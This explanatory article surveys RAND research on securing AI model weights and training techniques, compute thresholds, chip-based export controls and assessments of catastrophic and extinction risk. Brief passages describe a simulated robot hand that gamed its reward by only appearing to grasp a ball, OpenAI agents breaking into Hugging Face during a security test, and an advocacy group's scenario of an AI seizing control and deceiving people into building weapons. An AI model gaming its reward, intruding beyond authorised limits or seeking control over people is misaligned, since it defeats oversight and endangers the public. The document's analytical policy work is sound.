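The rule for deciding what counts as feasible takes no account of repeated attempts, although *Securing AI Model Weights* notes that they raise the odds of success. A rating of 1 describes a single operation and can mean a chance as high as 20%. If ten attackers each had an independent 15% chance, at least one would succeed about 80% of the time (1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80). The problem is greatest for OC1 and OC2, since amateurs and opportunists are far more numerous than state agencies.

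Nevo and colleagues presented the benchmarks as preliminary suggestions and said companies should not treat them as a standard. They left out what governments could do to help, misuse of models through normal customer access, and models that developers release openly. They reasoned that guarding particular copies of a model is pointless once anyone can download it.

Supporters of open models questioned the need to secure model weights. VentureBeat quoted a Stanford policy brief that found "quite limited" evidence that open models add risk beyond closed models and older technology. William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, said it was "too late" to worry about leaks because the weights of capable models were already free online. Nicolas Patry, an engineer at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, argued that openness improves security because anyone can inspect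 the model.

Nevo replied that he was not worried about current models but thought it "eminently plausible" that models would have significant national security importance within two years. Anthropic's precautionary protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 give his forecast some support. Falcon's point still applies, because securing a model does little good if attackers can download an equally capable one for free.

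### Use by governments and companies

*Securing AI Model Weights* thanks Anne Neuberger, then President Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology; Chris Inglis, the first US National Cyber Director; and Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the US AI Safety Institute. Not everyone consulted endorsed every conclusion, and the report states that it does not necessarily represent the government's views. These contacts could plausibly have helped the report influence federal policy, but they are weak evidence that any agency adopted its security levels.

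There is much stronger evidence that companies have used the report. Google DeepMind (2025) added recommended security levels to its safety framework in February 2025. The April 2026 version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), ties RAND's levels to what a model can do. Google recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams at a comparable cost.

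Google recommends its own level, "2+", for models that could add to the risk of severe harm through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation. It consists of SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, the attackers RAND designed SL3 to defend against. For weapons, Google argues that the people a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it with OC3 methods. But a more capable group could steal the weights and sell them to those people or publish them, and Google acknowledges that a leak could be highly damaging.

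Google adopted RAND's security goals but not its lists of measures, citing RAND's statement that the benchmarks are not a complete standard. This is a fair reading of the report, but it means two companies could both claim SL3 with very different defences, even though RAND wanted to give companies and policymakers a shared understanding of how security measures translate into actual security.

The recommendations also do not show how secure Google's models are. The framework does not state which level Google meets. Google says its security may often exceed the recommended levels, but it can also accept a lower level, for instance if its models are as secure as similar models elsewhere.

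The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for two kinds of AI: those that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. Anthropic addresses this recommendation to the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following it alone. It describes its own planned protections against weapons risks using its internal ASL-3 standard rather than a RAND level. It also plans "moonshot" research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers, which is the aim of SL5.

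Anthropic (2026) introduced this approach in February 2026, quoting RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible" to illustrate how hard the strongest protections would be for one company. The quotation gives limited support to the new policy, because Anthropic recommends SL4, which RAND never called impossible.

Anthropic's main argument, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, is that some commitments make sense only if its rivals match them, since it might otherwise fall behind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that if safety requires these measures, then by Anthropic's own reasoning anything less from it is presumably insufficient. Anthropic's argument is weaker when its own model is ahead, and strongest when a rival has an equally capable model with weaker security, because a thief could steal that one instead.

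### Securing ideas as well as weights

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied how to protect the techniques that make AI models better or cheaper, which RAND's 2024 report had largely set aside. Nevo was again a co-author, now for the merged Center on AI, Security, and Technology. The team consulted 20 experts in connection with a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, which half of them attended in person. They identified 44 attack vectors and proposed five "insight security levels" for the same five classes of attacker as in the 2024 report.

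Such techniques are valuable because they reduce the compute that a model needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research that found that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of nearly three in a year (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8). Stolen weights are useful immediately, while a stolen technique is useful only to someone with enough compute, data and engineers, but it can improve every model they build afterwards.

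Techniques are also harder to protect than weights. They exist in code, documents and people's heads, and an important one may be short enough to explain in a conversation. In the 2024 report, every attack in the human intelligence category had a rating of 1 for both OC1 and OC2. The experts in the new study considered human and other non-cyber threats highly feasible for all five classes. The two sets of ratings are not directly comparable, because the new ones came from yes-or-no judgements. But the difference makes sense, because an employee can accidentally give away an idea by talking, and terabytes of weights are too large to leak that way.

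Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend compartmentalisation, which means limiting how many people and systems hold each piece of knowledge. They think frontier developers could probably start on the first three security levels immediately. The top two could require isolated facilities, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and some of these measures might need government help. They expect protecting knowledge to reduce productivity more than protecting weights does, because a company can lock up a file but its researchers need to talk to each other.

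## Compute thresholds, chip controls and catastrophic risk

Compute attracted RAND's researchers as a point of oversight because the chips that train frontier models are physical objects, which a government can in principle count and trace. Model weights and training techniques, by contrast, are information, which a thief can copy while leaving the originals in place.

In his September 2023 testimony, Alstott told senators that developing a model begins with a concentration of thousands of advanced chips, and that the training run costs millions of dollars and would soon cost billions. Once a developer publishes the model in full, he said, its spread "essentially cannot be stopped". Monitoring the chips therefore gives a government time to act before there is a model to release.

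Very few companies can make these chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). It is much harder to know where the chips end up than who makes them. CSIS cites analysts' estimates that over a million of Nvidia's deliberately weakened chips have reached China through grey markets, and an allegation that Huawei got more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies.

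### The thresholds and their arithmetic

Alstott offered his thresholds as examples. The thresholds in the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President, 2023) applied only until the Commerce Department set its own.

| | Alstott's testimony | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
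| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | No separate threshold | More than 10^23 operations |
| Computing clusters | More than 10,000 advanced AI chips | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits a second |

The model thresholds match, but the cluster thresholds are far apart. Suppose that a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of a leading AI chip in 2023, and that it manages 40% of this in practice because it often has to wait for data. Then 10,000 chips perform

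10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second

and reach 10^26 operations after 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days. Alstott's two figures therefore fit together: his cluster threshold is about the size at which a company could train a model above his model threshold within a year.

At full speed, the same 10,000 chips would perform 10^19 operations a second, a tenth of the order's cluster threshold, so reaching the threshold would take about 100,000 chips. Fewer might have been enough, because chips work faster at lower precision and the order did not specify the precision of the calculations. A company with 50,000 chips could have trained a model of 10^26 operations in about two months and would have had to report the model but not the cluster.

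The gap mattered more for foreign customers of US cloud companies. By default, the order's planned reports on these customers covered only training runs that passed both the model threshold and the cluster threshold. A foreign customer who rented those 50,000 chips for two months would have passed only the model threshold.

The threshold for biological models was one-thousandth of the general one. On the same assumptions, training on 10,000 chips would exceed it in about seven hours.

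### Compute as a proxy for capability

Compute thresholds are based on the number of operations used to train a model, and two models trained with the same number can differ greatly in what they can do. Better algorithms, better data and more time to work on each answer all improve a model's abilities without adding to the count. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too fast for such thresholds to work well.

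The same year, Lennart Heim, who also worked on RAND's study of chip controls, and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds as a first filter. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before they start, and a high threshold spares small companies. Regulators can then use tests of the model itself to decide what else its developer must do. The order used its threshold in much this way, since developers who exceeded it only had to report.

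A fixed compute threshold gets worse every year at catching the models that matter. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, the rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, it falls tenfold in about 27 months (8 × log₂10 ≈ 26.6). Performance that required 10^26 operations in October 2023, when Biden signed the executive order, would then require only 10^25 by early 2026.

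On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, because the disclosure says only "most". Even so, the order's original threshold would have missed some frontier models if it had still been in force.

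The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In that incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25.

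McCandlish expected the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believed it trains its models more efficiently. This makes the recommendation more credible than one that would mainly burden competitors. He wanted regulators to keep using compute as a measure, but also to consider a model's actual abilities and the speed of AI-assisted research.

One alternative is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies set common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so in that respect it is closer to capability than compute is. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models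 learn to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan thought loss was an excellent research tool but had drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The Anthropic figures also matter for international agreements. backslashN worried that many proposed agreements depend on monitoring large clusters, and that smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough to train dangerous models. The earlier arithmetic supports this concern, because 1,000 of the same chips would reach 10^25 operations in about 290 days. Inspectors would therefore have to find clusters a tenth of the size.

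### Controls built into chips

In January 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper about building limits into AI chips. The paper responded to a question from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. When the bureau tightened its rules on AI chips in October 2023, it asked whether technical features could justify exempting some restricted products. It was especially interested in features that would stop buyers from combining many chips to train large models.

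Kulp and colleagues considered two mechanisms. In the first, offline licensing, the manufacturer gives each chip its own identity and a way to check digital signatures. A licensor, such as the manufacturer or a regulator, then issues a signed licence that lets that particular chip do a limited amount of work. The chip tracks its use and stops or slows down when the licence runs out. The owner then has to apply for another, which the licensor can refuse if the chip has gone to a banned buyer, so a smuggled chip would be useful only until its licence ran out. The system is "offline" because the owner can load the licence as a file, without connecting the chip to the internet.

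The second mechanism, the "fixed set", limits how chips connect. The manufacturer assigns each chip to a small group. Chips exchange data at full speed within their group but slowly with anything outside it. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so a buyer could not simply join many groups to train one. The buyer could still use each group to run models or train small ones.

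Training a model with 10^26 operations on a set of 256 of the chips assumed earlier would take about 31 years, while 10^25 operations would take only about three. The limit on set size would therefore need to tighten as algorithms and chips improved, but a manufacturer cannot easily shrink sets that customers already own.

Both mechanisms have to work even if whoever has the chip tries to defeat them. A state with a good laboratory could take chips apart to look for flaws, and anyone who stole the licensor's signing key could forge licences for every chip that accepted it. Chips already on the market have neither mechanism. Training methods that need less communication between groups of chips would also weaken the fixed set.

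Buyers may object as well. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a parallel proposal that the Center for a New American Security published in the same month as RAND's paper, argued that export controls have to be far-reaching to work on their own, which harms American companies and may encourage other countries to build supply chains without them. Controls on the chip itself could allow narrower export restrictions and more sales. But foreign customers might avoid a chip that another country's government can switch off, and the controls would then cause some of the harm they were meant to prevent.

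### From exemption to requirement

The Bureau of Industry and Security had asked which features should qualify a chip for an exemption, and some later proposals took the same approach. In December 2024, CNAS (2024) recommended that the Commerce Department define a set of security features and exempt chips that had them from new export restrictions. This would give manufacturers a commercial reason to develop the features.

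The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, would instead make security features compulsory. According to CSIS, it would require them before export on chips classed as 3A090 or 4A090, the same two classes that Kulp and colleagues had studied. It might require regular checks of a chip's location, among other features. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location verification.

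Location checks are less ambitious than RAND's two mechanisms and easier to introduce. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal to the Bureau of Industry and Security, favours a method based on delay. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow reply doesn't prove the chip is farther away, because the network may be congested.

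The proposal says that this method could use functions already present on advanced chips, while some other mechanisms might take years of research to secure. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which Kulp co-wrote, notes that location reports could also help honest owners show that they had not diverted their chips. But location reports don't show what a chip is doing or who is renting it over the internet. Offline licensing and fixed sets come closer to controlling how chips are used.

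The engineering has developed more slowly than the policy. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) classified 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, and found that engineers had hardly examined the ones that policy proposals rely on. More than two years after RAND's paper, it was still unclear how well the paper's mechanisms would withstand an owner determined to defeat them. RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology continues to study compute as "an instrument of AI policy".

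### The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment

RAND's work on chips also appeared in a much broader study for the Department of Homeland Security. A 2022 law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, required the department and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess threats to human civilisation over the next 30 years. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, quotes the law's definition of an existential risk as one that could lead to human extinction. A global catastrophic risk only has to be enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization".

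Willis, Narayanan and colleagues wrote *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) at the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which RAND runs for the Department of Homeland Security. They reviewed published work on six hazards and ran no experiments. TASP did not write the report, but in the acknowledgements the researchers thank Matheny for advice and Alstott and Nevo for introductions to other scholars.

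| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Asteroid or comet | An impact with global devastation about every 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades |
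| Severe pandemic | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for accidents and engineered pathogens |
| Supervolcano | An eruption about every 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen, limited on when and where |

The figure for a supervolcano works out to a probability of about 0.2% over 30 years, but no such calculation is possible for AI. Willis and colleagues use "deeply uncertain" to mean that experts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the risk works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. They found that overall global catastrophic risk had been rising, but could not say with any confidence how much the risk from AI would change.

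Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop, who worked on the AI chapter, treated AI mainly as an amplifier of other dangers, "like pouring gas on a fire". AI has no direct physical effect, but attackers can use it, and it can fail inside systems that people depend on. One way it can fail is by pursuing a measurable substitute for the real goal. In a 2017 experiment, a person rewarded a simulated robot hand whenever it seemed to have grabbed a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

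The chapter's conclusions about AI taking control from humanity are stronger than its evidence allows. It calls the likelihood over a century "unknowable" but finds "no compelling evidence" that such a takeover could happen within 30 years. It cites two works for this, one on AI consciousness and one on whether language models really gain abilities suddenly, and neither settles whether people could lose control. When there is little evidence either way, a lack of evidence for a takeover is a poor reason to think it unlikely.

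Kalra and Lathrop also reported surveys of AI researchers. In a 2022 survey, the median respondent among 559 gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. They presented such figures as evidence of the field's opinions, which is reasonable because the respondents had no record of past AI catastrophes to learn from.

The chapter lists ways to reduce the risk, such as human oversight, monitoring after release, and even a pause in AI development until safety protocols exist. It cites Kulp and colleagues on controlling who can get the hardware for large AI systems. But it treats recovery from an AI catastrophe as "not applicable" because one could happen in too many unknown ways. This fits badly with the idea that AI amplifies other disasters. If AI makes a pandemic worse, the food stockpiles and medical measures that the assessment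 recommends for other disasters would still help.

### Whether AI could cause extinction

*Is AI an Existential Risk?*, a RAND newsletter from 12 March 2024, introduced a discussion in which five RAND experts each named what they saw as the biggest risks from AI and considered whether any might be catastrophic or existential. A RAND spokesperson later told Fox News that RAND did not view AI through the lens of "existential threat". The spokesperson may have been describing RAND's general approach, but some of its researchers were clearly studying existential risk.

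In May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They examined how AI might help kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate damage to the climate. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, they found that extinction was possible but extremely difficult to cause, and that pandemics were a more plausible route than the other two. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reported that AI could still do enormous damage if someone programmed it to and it had access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. Vermeer favoured stronger safety measures over shutting down AI research.

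In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory objected that RAND had underestimated what an AI could do once it was in control. It argued that such an AI could order some people to kill others, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext. It also argued that the AI would not have to hurry, because people would probably never regain control.

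If an AI did gain permanent control, RAND's finding that extinction is hard to achieve would be much less reassuring, because many of the obstacles to extinction are things survivors could use to fight back. But this objection assumes the hardest step, which is gaining and keeping that control. The disagreement depends largely on whether an AI could do this, and the scenarios of war, disease and climate damage give only indirect evidence about it.
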